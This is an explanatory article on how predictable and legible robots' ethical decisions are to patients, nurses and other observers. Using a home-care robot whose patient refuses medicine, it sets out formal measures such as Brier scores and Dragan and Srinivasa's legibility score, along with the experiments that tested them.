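# Predictability and legibility of robots' ethical decisions

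## Robots that make ethical decisions and the people who observe them

A robot is predictable to the people around it to the extent that they can say in advance what it will do. It is legible to the extent that they can watch it and infer, quickly and confidently, what it is trying to achieve. A warehouse worker who has to keep clear of a moving robot arm wants it to be both. Predictability and legibility become moral concerns when a robot's choices affect people's welfare, rights or freedom, as they do when machines drive cars or look after people who live alone. Researchers in machine ethics, who study how to build machines that behave well, ask which of those choices are right. Whether the people affected should be able to foresee the choices, or understand them afterwards, is a separate question.

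A home-care robot might remind an elderly patient to take her medicine. If she refuses, the robot can remind her again, accept the refusal, or notify a supervisor, such as a nurse who works elsewhere. Nurses and relatives often face the same choice, and they don't always agree on it.

### What counts as an ethical decision

The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) gives the standard engineering definition of a robot as a programmed mechanism with powered moving parts that travels, handles objects or positions them with a degree of autonomy. Autonomy here means only that the machine can do its intended task from its own sensing, without a human stepping in, so an arm that a person steers from a distance doesn't qualify. Alaieri and Vellino, in *Ethical Decision Making in Robots* (2016), add that a robot must be able to decide how to carry out its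 tasks.

Chatbots fall outside both definitions because they have no body. The same two information scientists argue in *A Decision-Making Model for Ethical (Ro)bots* that decisions work similarly in software and in hardware, so research on programs can still help explain how a robot chooses. It helps less with legibility, because a chatbot makes no physical movements from which an observer could infer its aims.

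An ethical decision is a robot's choice among actions that differ in how they affect people's welfare, rights or freedom. A robot that fits parts on a car assembly line can injure someone, but it does not make ethical decisions because, as Alaieri and Vellino point out, it repeats a fixed routine and chooses nothing. A chess program chooses constantly, but its choices are not ethical decisions because they do not affect anyone's welfare.

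The philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), sorted machines into four grades:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose actions help or harm people, whether or not anyone intended it. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually as safety or security features. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is one.
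- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict.
- A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (thoughts that are about something). Normal adult humans are the main example.

Devices for taking medicine illustrate the first three grades of ethical agent. A pillbox with an alarm is an ethical impact agent. A dispenser that locks after each dose, so that nobody can take two, is an implicit ethical agent. The home-care robot is an explicit ethical agent if it weighs the harm of a missed dose against the patient's right to refuse it.

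Moor allowed in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) that implicit and explicit ethical agents may sometimes differ only in degree, and in 2009 still thought of sophisticated explicit agents as futuristic. The roboticist Alan Winfield argued in Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015) that one of Winfield's own robots was already an explicit ethical agent, because it simulated the consequences of each possible action before choosing one. But the robot followed hard-coded rules for minimising harm and could not justify its choices afterwards, and Winfield also called it an "ethical zombie".

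The step from implicit to explicit matters most to someone living with the machine. The locking dispenser responds the same way every time, so its user will learn the pattern within a week. A robot that weighs considerations may respond to the same "no, not today" differently on Tuesday than on Monday, because the medicine is different or because the user has now missed two doses.

### From sensing to acting

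Alaieri and Vellino divide what happens inside a robot into five stages. In the medicine case they would run roughly as follows.

1. *Obtain information.* The microphone picks up the patient's answer, and the camera shows the pill still on the table.
2. *Analyse it.* Software classifies the answer as a refusal and works out what a missed dose would do to her.
3. *Generate options.* Remind again, accept, notify.
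4. *Select one.*
5. *Act.* The robot speaks, moves away or sends a message.

In their account, ethics enters at the third and fourth stages. At the third, a fixed rule can exclude an option, so a robot that may never hold a patient down does not weigh the benefits of doing so. At the fourth, the robot needs a standard for comparing the remaining options, and Alaieri and Vellino consider two. A utilitarian robot estimates the consequences of each option and picks the one with the greatest overall benefit. A deontological robot follows duties that hold whatever the consequences, such as the philosopher Bernard Gert's rules "do not deprive of freedom" and "do your duty". Those two rules could easily conflict when a patient refuses a pill, and the robot would then need a further method for resolving the conflict.

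This probably draws the ethical part too narrowly. If the patient says "later" and the software records it as "no", the robot may apply an excellent moral principle and still do the wrong thing, because the mistake happened at the second stage. Alaieri and Vellino also propose a ten-stage version of the model, where a similar mistake can happen in a filter that comes before the robot generates any options. If the situation resembles one the robot has already dealt with, it can reuse the old decision and skip the ethical comparison. If the filter defines resemblance too broadly, a robot that let the patient skip a vitamin on Monday might let her skip a heart drug on Tuesday.

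A person in the room with the robot can see and hear much of what it senses in the first stage and see what it does in the fifth, but cannot observe the three stages in between.

Designers have three ways to give a robot its ethical standard. In *top-down ethics*, programmers write explicit principles into the machine. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) gives "do not harm" and "do not lie" as typical examples from current systems. In *bottom-up ethics*, the machine learns from examples or experience. The model Delphi, for instance, learned to predict moral verdicts from 1.7 million human annotations (*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, 2026). In *hybrid ethics*, the machine learns within fixed principles. One design, in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), starts from reinforcement learning, where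 a machine learns by collecting rewards, and adds explicit reasoning about norms to guide its moral choices. Alaieri and Vellino, who hold that people can trust a robot's moral decisions only if those decisions are predictable and explainable, also favour a hybrid.

The labels describe where a robot's ethics came from, but not whether they are still changing. A robot can do all its learning before it leaves the factory, whereas an *adaptive system* keeps changing its decision rule after people start using it.

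### The refused medicine

In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) call this case the "Medication Dilemma" and simulate a version in which the resident acknowledges the reminder but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. The robot can report the incident to a care worker immediately, log it and reset the timer, or remind the resident again.

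The options in their set-up overlap more than they seem to. A robot that only ever repeats its reminder is, in effect, accepting the refusal. Accepting a refusal also doesn't hide it, because a care worker reads the log several times a week.

Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems wrote a story for Robohub's *Survey* (2016) in which three values conflict when Annie, an elderly woman, refuses her medication at home. Her *welfare* is a reason to get her to take it, though how strong a reason depends on the medicine. Her *autonomy*, the right of a competent adult to decide about her own treatment, is a reason to accept her refusal, and even reminders begin to infringe it if there are enough of them. Her *privacy* is a reason not to tell anyone. The survey asked readers how far a robot might go against Annie's privacy and autonomy for the sake of her well-being.

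A robot has no fixed ranking of values to apply when a resident refuses a pill, because the refusal can resemble cases where people rank those values differently. In interviews for *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025), every group of stakeholders put autonomy ahead of care when a resident turned down a therapy session after the robot's reminder. But on whether residents could walk back to their rooms alone, one caregiver said that safety came first in some situations.

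A real robot comes close to the invented one. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, describe how they programmed Nao, a humanoid robot, to bring a patient medicine and give reminders. A supervisor, typically a physician, enters when the medicine is due, the most harm that could come from missing it and how long that harm would take to occur, along with the same two figures for the benefit. From these numbers the robot calculates how far it is satisfying or violating its duties to secure the benefit, prevent harm and respect the patient's autonomy, and these levels change over time. The robot reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to not reminding, and it emails the supervisor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

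In Anderson and Anderson's example in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, notifying scores +1 on preventing harm and −1 on respecting autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and +1. Subtracting the second pair from the first gives (2, −2), so notifying is two degrees better on harm and two degrees worse on autonomy. The robot's principle, which software inferred from cases that ethicists had settled, favours notifying whenever it is at least one degree better on harm. The robot therefore notifies, even though the loss of autonomy is as large as the gain in safety.

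The outcome changes when less is at stake. In a scenario the Andersons wrote to illustrate the approach, a robot called ETHEL reminds a resident to take a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. He is busy talking and says he'll take it later, and ETHEL accepts that. ETHEL reminds him again when, according to a doctor, he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine. He ignores the reminder, so ETHEL explains the problem to him. When he doesn't answer, it goes to find a nurse.

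So the Andersons' robot can serve as the real model for the case, since it chooses among the same three actions. It is a demonstration, though, and it differs from the invented robot in ways that matter:

- It takes for granted that the patient is an adult and competent to decide. A patient with dementia would need a different principle.
- Its duties do not include privacy, so an email about her refusal counts against her autonomy and nothing else. The gap persists in the Andersons' later work. Slides of theirs on the website of Internet2 (2017), a US university networking consortium, list seven duties for an eldercare robot, among them keeping commitments and preventing immobility, and privacy is still missing.
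- Its principle was complete before the robot met any patient. That makes it a hybrid, with duties from moral theory and a learned way of ranking them, but not an adaptive system.

The home-care robot in the running example must also take privacy into account, and some versions keep learning in the patient's home.

### Who observes the robot

An observer is anyone who judges the robot or anticipates what it will do. Each observer forms expectations from an *observer model*, a set of beliefs about the robot's aims, abilities and rules. These models differ a good deal from person to person, and people need them to be right at different times.

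*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) sets out such differences for a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems. The IEEE, an engineers' association, published the finished version as *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022). The draft distinguishes end users, bystanders and the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers with their expert witnesses. It counts operators among the people who apply the standard, not among those who benefit from it. That fits home care badly, because the nurse who receives the robot's message depends on it as much as anyone. A draft revision of ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025) defines an operator as the person who changes a robot's parameters and programs and starts, monitors and stops it. By that definition, whoever enters the harm figures for the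 patient's medicine does part of an operator's job.

| Observer | Knows already | Needs to know | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her own reasons, and what the robot did on earlier days | What it will do if she refuses, and why it did what it did | Before she answers, and straight afterwards |
| Bystander, such as a visiting neighbour | Next to nothing | That it is a machine, what it is doing and what it records | On the spot |
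| Operator, here the supervising nurse or doctor | The settings and the medical stakes | Which refusals will lead to a message and which won't | When setting the robot up, and when a message arrives or fails to |
| Accident investigator | How things turned out | What the robot sensed, what it chose and on what grounds | After the harm |
| Regulator | What the manufacturer has submitted | How the maker tested the robot and, if it learns, what data it learned from | Before it enters people's homes |

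The draft standard grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for each group. For users, level 1 requires a manual, level 3 a function that answers "why did you just do that?", and level 4 a function that answers "what would you do if … ?". Winfield and colleagues give the example of a user asking a care robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. For investigators, level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and outputs. The log doesn't have to include the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions until level 4.

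A robot can serve one observer well and another badly. A complete log is what an investigator wants, but it doesn't help a patient predict what will happen if she refuses a dose. It may even harm her, since it records every dose she has refused. Winfield and colleagues accept that transparency is in tension with privacy, and they say an assessment of the ethical risks in each case should determine the right level of transparency.

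Three questions follow. Must the people who observe a robot be able to foresee or understand its ethical decisions, and if so, which people? Can a robot that learns its ethics, or keeps adapting once it is in the home, meet that requirement? And what is lost by meeting it if the most predictable robot is not the one that treats its patient best?

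## What it means for a moral decision to be predictable

Saying that a robot's moral decisions are predictable doesn't specify who can predict them, what exactly that person can predict, or how far ahead. A nurse might be able to predict what a home-care robot will decide this evening but not next month, while the patient might not be able to predict its decisions at all.

### By whom, of what, and how far ahead

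*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines unpredictability as the error that remains when the best available forecaster makes predictions with fixed amounts of data, time and computing power. Giving the forecaster more of these can therefore make the same machine more predictable. The paper gives the example of six self-driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A's performance depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, so a passenger who knows the route can judge whether to get in. Car B's depends on fog. Predicting how well cars C and D will do requires knowing both, and no simple formula based on bends and fog works for E or F.

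Home-care robots could differ in how predictable they are to different people. If a robot's response to a patient refusing medicine depends only on which medicine it is, the patient can learn the pattern. If the response also depends on an overnight blood pressure reading that only the nurse sees, the nurse may predict it well when the patient can only guess. The robot's builders can also find its behaviour hard to predict. Héder (2020) lists reasons why an autonomous system's behaviour is opaque even at the design stage, including the effects of having a body, gaps in what the designers know, and behaviour that emerges only when the parts interact.

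An observer might want to predict the robot's choice or only its result. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* is mostly about results such as success and safety, on the grounds that anticipating every step is impractical and often unnecessary. But a patient who objects to the robot messaging the nurse wants to know whether it will do so, even if her health will be the same either way.

*Generating Plans that Predict Themselves* (Fisac, Liu and colleagues, 2018) defines a plan's *t-predictability* as the probability that an observer who knows the robot's goal and has watched its first *t* actions will correctly infer all the rest. In an online experiment, 200 people saw the first zero, one or two moves of robots that had to visit five or six targets, then guessed the order of the remaining targets. People generally guessed best when the robot had optimized its plan for the number of moves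 they saw. Robots that planned for two observed moves often started oddly, but those moves left only one sensible way to finish. Some people who saw fewer than two moves called this behavior "all over the place".

The patient must decide whether to refuse before the robot responds, so for her *t* is zero. If she can tell what the robot is doing only after it starts a message to the nurse, she finds out too late.

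### Acts, policies and limits

*Act-level predictability* means foreseeing the robot's choice in a particular case, for example that it will remind the patient at nine if she refuses tonight's heart drug. *Policy-level predictability* means foreseeing the general pattern or the odds, for example that the robot accepts most refusals of painkillers and notifies the nurse about roughly half the refusals of heart drugs. A policy can also have limits, such as never restraining a patient. Limits deserve separate treatment because an observer can be certain of one while knowing very little else. The patient may be sure that the robot won't hold her down but have no idea whether it will remind her, accept her refusal or notify the nurse.

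Establishing a limit also takes different evidence from estimating the odds. An observer can estimate the odds by watching for a few weeks, but watching is weak evidence for "never", which covers every future case. If the robot has dealt with 1,000 refusals and restrained nobody, the true rate of restraint could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at the usual 95% confidence level. The robot's construction is better evidence. Anyone who looks at a robot without arms can predict that it won't restrain a patient. If it has arms, somebody has to inspect the software that controls them, and the patient has to trust whoever did.

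Observers can sometimes predict where a machine's choices will lead without being able to predict the choices themselves. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's programmers could not store a reply to every position, because chess has too many. Even if they could have, the machine would have played no better than they did, and none of them could have beaten Kasparov. So they gave up the ability to predict its moves, but they could justifiably expect those moves to lead towards a win, because the program worked out the consequences of moves more accurately than they could.

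Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that the programmers of an AI that acts across many domains may be unable to predict its specific behaviour, even if they do everything right. They may know only that it will be safe. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to an aircraft engineer who has no idea how the plane will fly but insists that the design is very safe, and they concede that the position sounds unenviable. They conclude that engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do, since they could not check its behaviour in every situation.

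The comparison with chess is weaker for moral decisions. Unlike in chess, no settled rules define success when a patient refuses a pill. Moral decisions also can't be judged by their results alone, as chess moves can. A message to the nurse may wrong the patient even if everything turns out well, so an assurance that the robot steers towards good outcomes doesn't cover whether it will wrong her, which she has reason to care about.

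### Determinism, reliability and consistency

A deterministic robot always makes the same choice when its inputs and internal state are the same. Determinism and predictability can each occur without the other, although Alaieri and Vellino seem to link them when they say they want robots to apply ethical principles in a way that is "deterministic and predictable".

Suppose the home-care robot responds to each refusal by working through thousands of ways the following week might go, then picks the option with the best total. The process is deterministic, but a slightly higher pulse reading could change the choice from accepting to notifying, and neither the patient nor the nurse can do the calculation. According to *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, a forecaster with unlimited computation could predict a deterministic system perfectly, but finding that forecaster is intractable in practice.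 Alaieri and Vellino imagine a machine that weighs many consequences and correctly picks the best option, while an onlooker who can't follow the calculation concludes that it acted unethically. An entry in the blog *Random thoughts on random topics* suggests that everyday unpredictability depends mainly on whether people can survey a system, which roughly means taking in how it works. On that view, people may find a short rule with some randomness easier to live with than a very long deterministic calculation.

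If two residents of a care home call the same robot at the same moment, with equally urgent needs, the robot might toss a fair coin to decide between them. Nobody can foresee whom it will help, but anyone who knows the rule can foresee the odds and that the robot won't favour the resident who complains more. The decision therefore has the lowest act-level predictability possible with two options, but complete policy-level predictability.

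Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, apply a standard distinction from uncertainty theory to such cases. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as the patient's about the calculating robot, comes from not having seen or learned enough, and more observation reduces it. *Aleatory* uncertainty, such as the residents' about the coin, comes from randomness in the system itself, so observation cannot remove it.

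An AI program can behave inconsistently even when programmers try to make it deterministic. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, five times on every task, with random sampling switched off wherever the model allowed it. Outcomes still varied, and the possible causes include rounding in the arithmetic and changes in server load. A robot that relied on such a model might accept a refusal on one run and notify the nurse on another, even with identical inputs.

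*Reliability*, in the ordinary sense, is how often a robot does what it should. A robot can be predictable without being reliable. If it notifies the nurse about every refusal, even of a vitamin, it will often make the wrong choice by most standards, yet everyone can foresee what it will do. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes the extreme case, in which a system always produces the worst possible outcome. The forecast "it will fail" is then always right, so unpredictability is zero.

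A success rate also doesn't show whether anyone can foresee the failures. Rabanser and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that fails on specific tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate. Two robots might each mishandle 10 refusals in 100. One goes wrong whenever the patient refuses eye drops, because its camera can't pick out the small bottle, so the nurse can take over the eye drops. The other's mistakes could happen with any refusal, so the nurse would have to check all 100.

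Engineers sometimes use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Rabanser and colleagues use it this way, as does *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), which draws on their work. When an agent reports 80% confidence, it should be right 80% of the time. A nurse could use these reports to decide when to check the robot's work, but they only indicate how likely a choice is to be correct, and the patient wants to know which choice the robot will make.

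*Consistency* means making the same choice whenever the case is the same. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of an agent's outcomes on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The fair coin also scores 0 if heads counts as success, although its odds are perfectly foreseeable.

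A consistent robot can look erratic to an observer who groups cases differently. For example, if the robot counts missed doses and the patient doesn't, she will see it respond differently to refusals that seem identical to her.

### The probability of what comes next

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, give a formal version for an observer who has seen part of a sequence of actions. The observer considers several possible models of the robot and, while watching, revises how likely each of them is. Predictability is proportional to the probability that the observer then gives to the true continuation, meaning what the robot will in fact do next:

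P(true continuation | actions seen) = Σ P(true continuation | actions seen, M) × P(M | actions seen)

The sum runs over every model M that the observer considers. The last factor in the published equation is P(M), but it must represent the observer's belief in M after watching, because the actions already seen are evidence about which model is right.

One of the candidates is an "unknown" model, which represents the observer's suspicion that they have misunderstood the robot or that it has broken down. This model treats all behaviours as equally likely and normally starts with less weight than the others.

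In an invented example, a patient refuses her pill, a robot reminds her, and she refuses again. The robot is about to notify the nurse, but the patient doesn't know that. She has three models of the robot in mind.

| Model | Her belief at the start | Chance of a reminder after the first refusal | Her belief after the reminder | Chance of notifying after the second refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
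| Deferential | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Unknown | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.33 |

A cautious robot was three times as likely as a deferential one to give the reminder, so her belief shifts towards "cautious". Multiplying the last two columns row by row and adding the results gives the probability she now assigns to the notification, 0.62. With her starting beliefs it would have been 0.46, so a single reminder has made the notification more predictable to her.

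*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) uses a simpler measure, the number of ways to finish the task that fit the observer's model. The fewer there are, the more predictable the behaviour. The measure doesn't account for how likely each option is, so three options score the same whether they are equally likely or one of them is almost certain. It also doesn't account for whether the observer's model is correct. If the patient wrongly believes that the robot can only accept her refusal, the count is one and the robot scores as perfectly predictable.

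Their book also distinguishes predictability from *explicability*, which is how closely behaviour matches what the observer expected. If the patient would find a reminder, an acceptance and a notification equally unsurprising, any of them would be explicable, but she couldn't predict which one the robot would choose. Behaviour can also be predictable without being explicable, as when a robot makes a strange opening move that leaves only one way to finish.

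### Scoring an observer's forecasts

Researchers can ask observers to state these probabilities as forecasts, then compare the forecasts with what happens. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The score ranges from 0, which is perfect, to 1. Someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.25.

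In the invented table below, three observers forecast whether the robot will notify the nurse after each of five refusals. The squared errors are in brackets.

| Refused dose | Did the robot notify? | Neighbour | Patient | Nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin, first refusal | No | 1.0 (1.00) | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.1 (0.01) |
| Painkiller, first refusal | No | 1.0 (1.00) | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.2 (0.04) |
| Heart drug, first refusal | No | 1.0 (1.00) | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.6 (0.36) |
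| Heart drug, second refusal | Yes | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.4 (0.36) | 0.9 (0.01) |
| Antibiotic, second refusal | Yes | 1.0 (0.00) | 0.4 (0.36) | 0.8 (0.04) |
| **Brier score** | | **0.60** | **0.24** | **0.09** |

The neighbour assumes that the robot reports everything, and predicts its decisions less accurately than someone who always says fifty-fifty. The patient has noticed that the robot notifies the nurse about two refusals in five. That estimate is exactly right at the policy level, but at the act level she can barely predict which refusals it will report. The nurse predicts individual cases much better, even though her forecasts average 0.52 and so overstate how often the robot notifies her.

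Because the error is squared, a forecaster minimizes her expected error by announcing the probability she believes. If the patient believes that the chance is 0.4 and announces *f*, her expected error is 0.4(1 − *f*)² + 0.6*f*², which reaches its minimum of 0.24 when *f* is 0.4. If the robot notified purely at random in 40% of cases, nobody could average less than 0.24 in the long run. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same calculation for a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for which the best forecaster averages 0.21. The nurse's error of 0.09 therefore suggests that the robot follows a pattern she has partly grasped, although with only five refusals it could be luck.

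Averages are a bad way to test limits. Suppose the patient forecasts, before each of 1,000 refusals, that the robot has no chance of restraining her, and it restrains her once. Her Brier score is 0.001, which is nearly perfect, even though the forecast that mattered most was wrong. For a similar reason, Rabanser and colleagues leave violations of safety rules out of their overall reliability score, because an average can hide the catastrophic harm done by an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time.

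Scoring people's predictions of a robot's decisions is a better test of its predictability than asking whether they find it predictable. Schuff and colleagues showed 200 people how a simple program sorted restaurant reviews into positive and negative, then had them predict its verdicts on new sentences. Participants also rated statements such as "I can tell which responses the system will likely give." The correlation between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly was only 0.05. In a more flexible statistical model, people who felt more able to predict the program were somewhat more often right. But when the researchers added randomness to the program, people predicted it correctly less often, while their ratings did not fall.

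Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own reading of the reviews. In an earlier test with meaningless coloured shapes, about which participants had no opinions, the ratings did vary with how predictable the program was. Moral decisions are probably more like the reviews. A patient who is convinced that the robot ought to respect her refusal may feel sure that it will, even if she has never seen what it does after a second missed dose.

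## Legibility: reading a robot's aims from its conduct

Working out what a robot is trying to achieve means reasoning from its actions to its goal, the reverse of predicting what it will do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa built a mathematical account of robot movement on this difference in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (2013). They argued that legibility and predictability are different properties that often conflict, whereas roboticists had often assumed that a robot's intentions will be clear if it moves as people expect.

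Their definitions concern a robot that is moving towards one of several possible goals, such as objects on a table.

- *Predictable motion* matches what an observer would expect if they knew the goal. The observer reasons from goal to action: she wants coffee, so she will pour beans into the grinder.
- *Legible motion* lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. The observer reasons from action to goal: she is pouring beans into the grinder, so she wants coffee.

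Handwriting can be predictable without being legible. Most people write their diaries in a quick scrawl, as their friends would expect, but the scrawl is hard to read. Predictability in this sense is narrower than the ability to say what a robot will do, because it assumes the observer already knows the goal.

### How the scores work

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out the mathematics in full. They start from a *cost function*, C, which scores each possible path by how inefficient an observer would find it. The simplest version is the length of the path. They mostly use one that adds up the squared speed along the path, so that a smooth, direct reach scores lowest. This approach rests on what psychologists call the principle of rational action, the idea that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently.

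The most predictable path to a known goal is then the cheapest one, and the score drops exponentially as the cost rises:

Predictability(path) = exp(−C[path])

A path that cost nothing would score 1. Every extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7.

Scoring legibility takes a model of how the observer guesses the goal. Suppose the robot's hand has moved from its starting point S to a point Q. For each candidate goal G, the observer's belief is

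P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is how likely G seemed beforehand, and V_G(Q) is the lowest possible cost of getting from Q to G. The fraction compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path already seen with the lowest possible cost of getting there from the start. If the hand's path so far adds little to that lowest cost, G is plausible. The sign ∝ means that the results for all the goals still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

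In an invented example, two bottles each stand 2 units from the hand, and paths are compared only by length. The hand moves 1 unit, which leaves it 1.1 units from the right-hand bottle and 2.3 from the left-hand one. Continuing straight to the right-hand bottle would make the whole path 0.1 units longer than the direct one, while continuing to the left-hand bottle would make it 1.3 units longer. An observer who initially thought the two bottles equally likely targets now gives the right-hand bottle a probability of 0.77.

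The legibility score follows the probability of the true goal over the whole movement, which lasts for a time T:

Legibility(path) = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt, with f(t) = T − t

This is a weighted average in which early moments count for more. A path scores 0.63 if an observer is split evenly between two goals until halfway through and certain after that, and 0.78 if the observer becomes certain after a quarter of the time. Roboticists still use this score, as in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026), which uses path length as the cost.

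Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion, which maximizes P(path | goal), from legible motion, which maximizes P(goal | path). The same path can do both when the efficient way to the true goal would make no sense for any other goal. For example, a robot that drives straight towards one end of a corridor is obviously not going to the other.

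The conflict appears when goals lie close together. If a hand reaches straight for the right-hand of two neighbouring bottles, most of its path would suit the left-hand bottle almost as well. To be legible, the hand has to swing out to the right, which people would not expect. With three objects in a row, though, the most legible path to the middle one is direct, because a swing to either side would suggest one of its neighbours.

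### Testing the scores on people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch videos in which a dot on a screen, a two-armed mobile robot called HERB, or a human whose head was out of the picture reached for one of two objects that stood close together. They prepared two paths for each: a direct one, which scored higher on predictability, and an exaggerated one, which scored higher on legibility.

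One set of participants knew the goal. They imagined and drew the path they expected, then watched the videos and rated from 1 to 7 how well each matched. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Other participants did not know the goal and stopped the video as soon as they thought they could identify it. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers scored more the faster they were given. The exaggerated path averaged 6.75 and the direct path 5.73, while random guessing would have averaged 2.5.

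Both effects were in the direction the theory predicted, but they were small. The choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation both in people's ratings and in how well they guessed.

The prediction about expectations also failed for HERB. By the formula, HERB's direct path was clearly the more predictable, at 0.54 against 0.42. Participants found the exaggerated path at least as expected. Some of them had drawn straight lines beforehand, and others had drawn something much like the exaggerated curve. (The direct path did better for the dot and the human. The paper prints a p-value of 0.28 for the human, which is probably a slip for 0.028, since it counts the result as significant.)

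To find out why, Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people without technical training how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle. They got five different answers:

- HERB would come in from the side, because its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object.
- It would come in from the side because a robot would be more careful than a human.
- It was too stiff to reach naturally, so it would move one joint at a time, in two straight lines.
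- It would grasp the bottle from above, which would suit its hand better.
- It would push against the other object and use it as a prop.

Each of these is a reasonable guess about what is efficient for a machine with that body. The problem was the cost function, and no single replacement would have suited all five people. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that a predictable robot would have to adapt to the particular person watching.

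Later evidence on the legibility score is mixed. Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, filmed a robot arm making eight hand-designed reaches. They showed 640 people the first quarter, half and three quarters of a reach, then all of it, and asked each time which object the arm was going for. They then compared ten published legibility scores with how often people guessed right. Most correlations were only about 0.5 in magnitude, and some had the wrong sign. In a second test, with 102 people and a simulated arm, the score from Dragan and colleagues correlated negatively with people's success, because it rated the straighter path as more legible. That test used only two paths, so it is weak evidence against the score. Viewing angle also affected people's guesses in this test, and eight of the ten scores ignore it. A patient lying in bed and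 a visitor at the door might therefore read the same movement differently.

### How much exaggeration people can follow

A robot can generate legible motion by starting with the direct path and altering it step by step to raise the legibility score. The resulting path bulges away from the object the robot isn't aiming for. The optimization produces this exaggeration without anyone programming it in. Animators have long used exaggeration in the same way, to make a character's intentions clear.

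Dragan and Srinivasa prove that, with two goals and their usual cost function, a wider bulge in the robot's path always improves the score, so the score sets no limit on the detour. This happens because the formula only compares the goals on its list. An enormous detour to the right is a terrible way to reach the right-hand bottle, but it is an even worse way to reach the left-hand one, so the formula assigns a higher and higher probability to the right-hand bottle as the detour grows. A person watching would be more likely to conclude that the robot had broken down, or that it was heading for neither bottle.

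*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore adds a limit called a *trust region*. The robot makes its path as legible as it can while keeping the path's cost at or below a fixed number, β. The name reflects the idea that the model of the observer can be trusted only while the motion stays fairly close to what people expect.

To find a good limit on exaggeration, the researchers showed 320 people the moving dot, each under one of seven conditions, from the direct path up to β = 320. People guessed the goal best at β = 40. The researchers had predicted that scores would eventually fall as exaggeration increased, but they found no significant drop. Most viewers of the widest path answered almost at once and others waited until the end, so the test did not measure what happened in between.

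In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path, named the goal and rated their confidence. Confidence, adjusted for wrong answers, was higher at β = 40 than for either the direct path or β = 320. People who saw the β = 320 path, the widest, were also much more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. The value 40 is specific to this set-up, and Dragan and Srinivasa say that a robot would have to learn the limit from its user or set it by how ambiguous the scene is.

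Sreedharan and colleagues found the same confusion with a different kind of task. Participants saw the route of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail. The robot could not turn back, and one route took it so far to one side that it could no longer reach the mail. By the usual legibility score, it should have been obvious that the robot was fetching coffee, but 27 of the 30 participants who saw this route said it was after neither. When another group saw a more direct route, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee. The researchers had partly invited the answer "neither" by telling participants that the robot might have other tasks and by putting a plant and a bin in the picture, though homes are also full of such objects.

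### Legible, explicable and transparent

The office experiment tested a claim about how legibility relates to explicability. As in their account of predictability, Sreedharan and colleagues suppose that the observer has several models of the robot, including the "unknown" one. Conduct is explicable to the extent that the observer believes one of the other models is right, no matter which, and legible to the extent that the observer believes the right model is among those with the robot's true aim. Conduct that fits several aims equally well can therefore be perfectly explicable but reveal very little about the robot's aim. Conduct that fits none of them is neither explicable nor legible.

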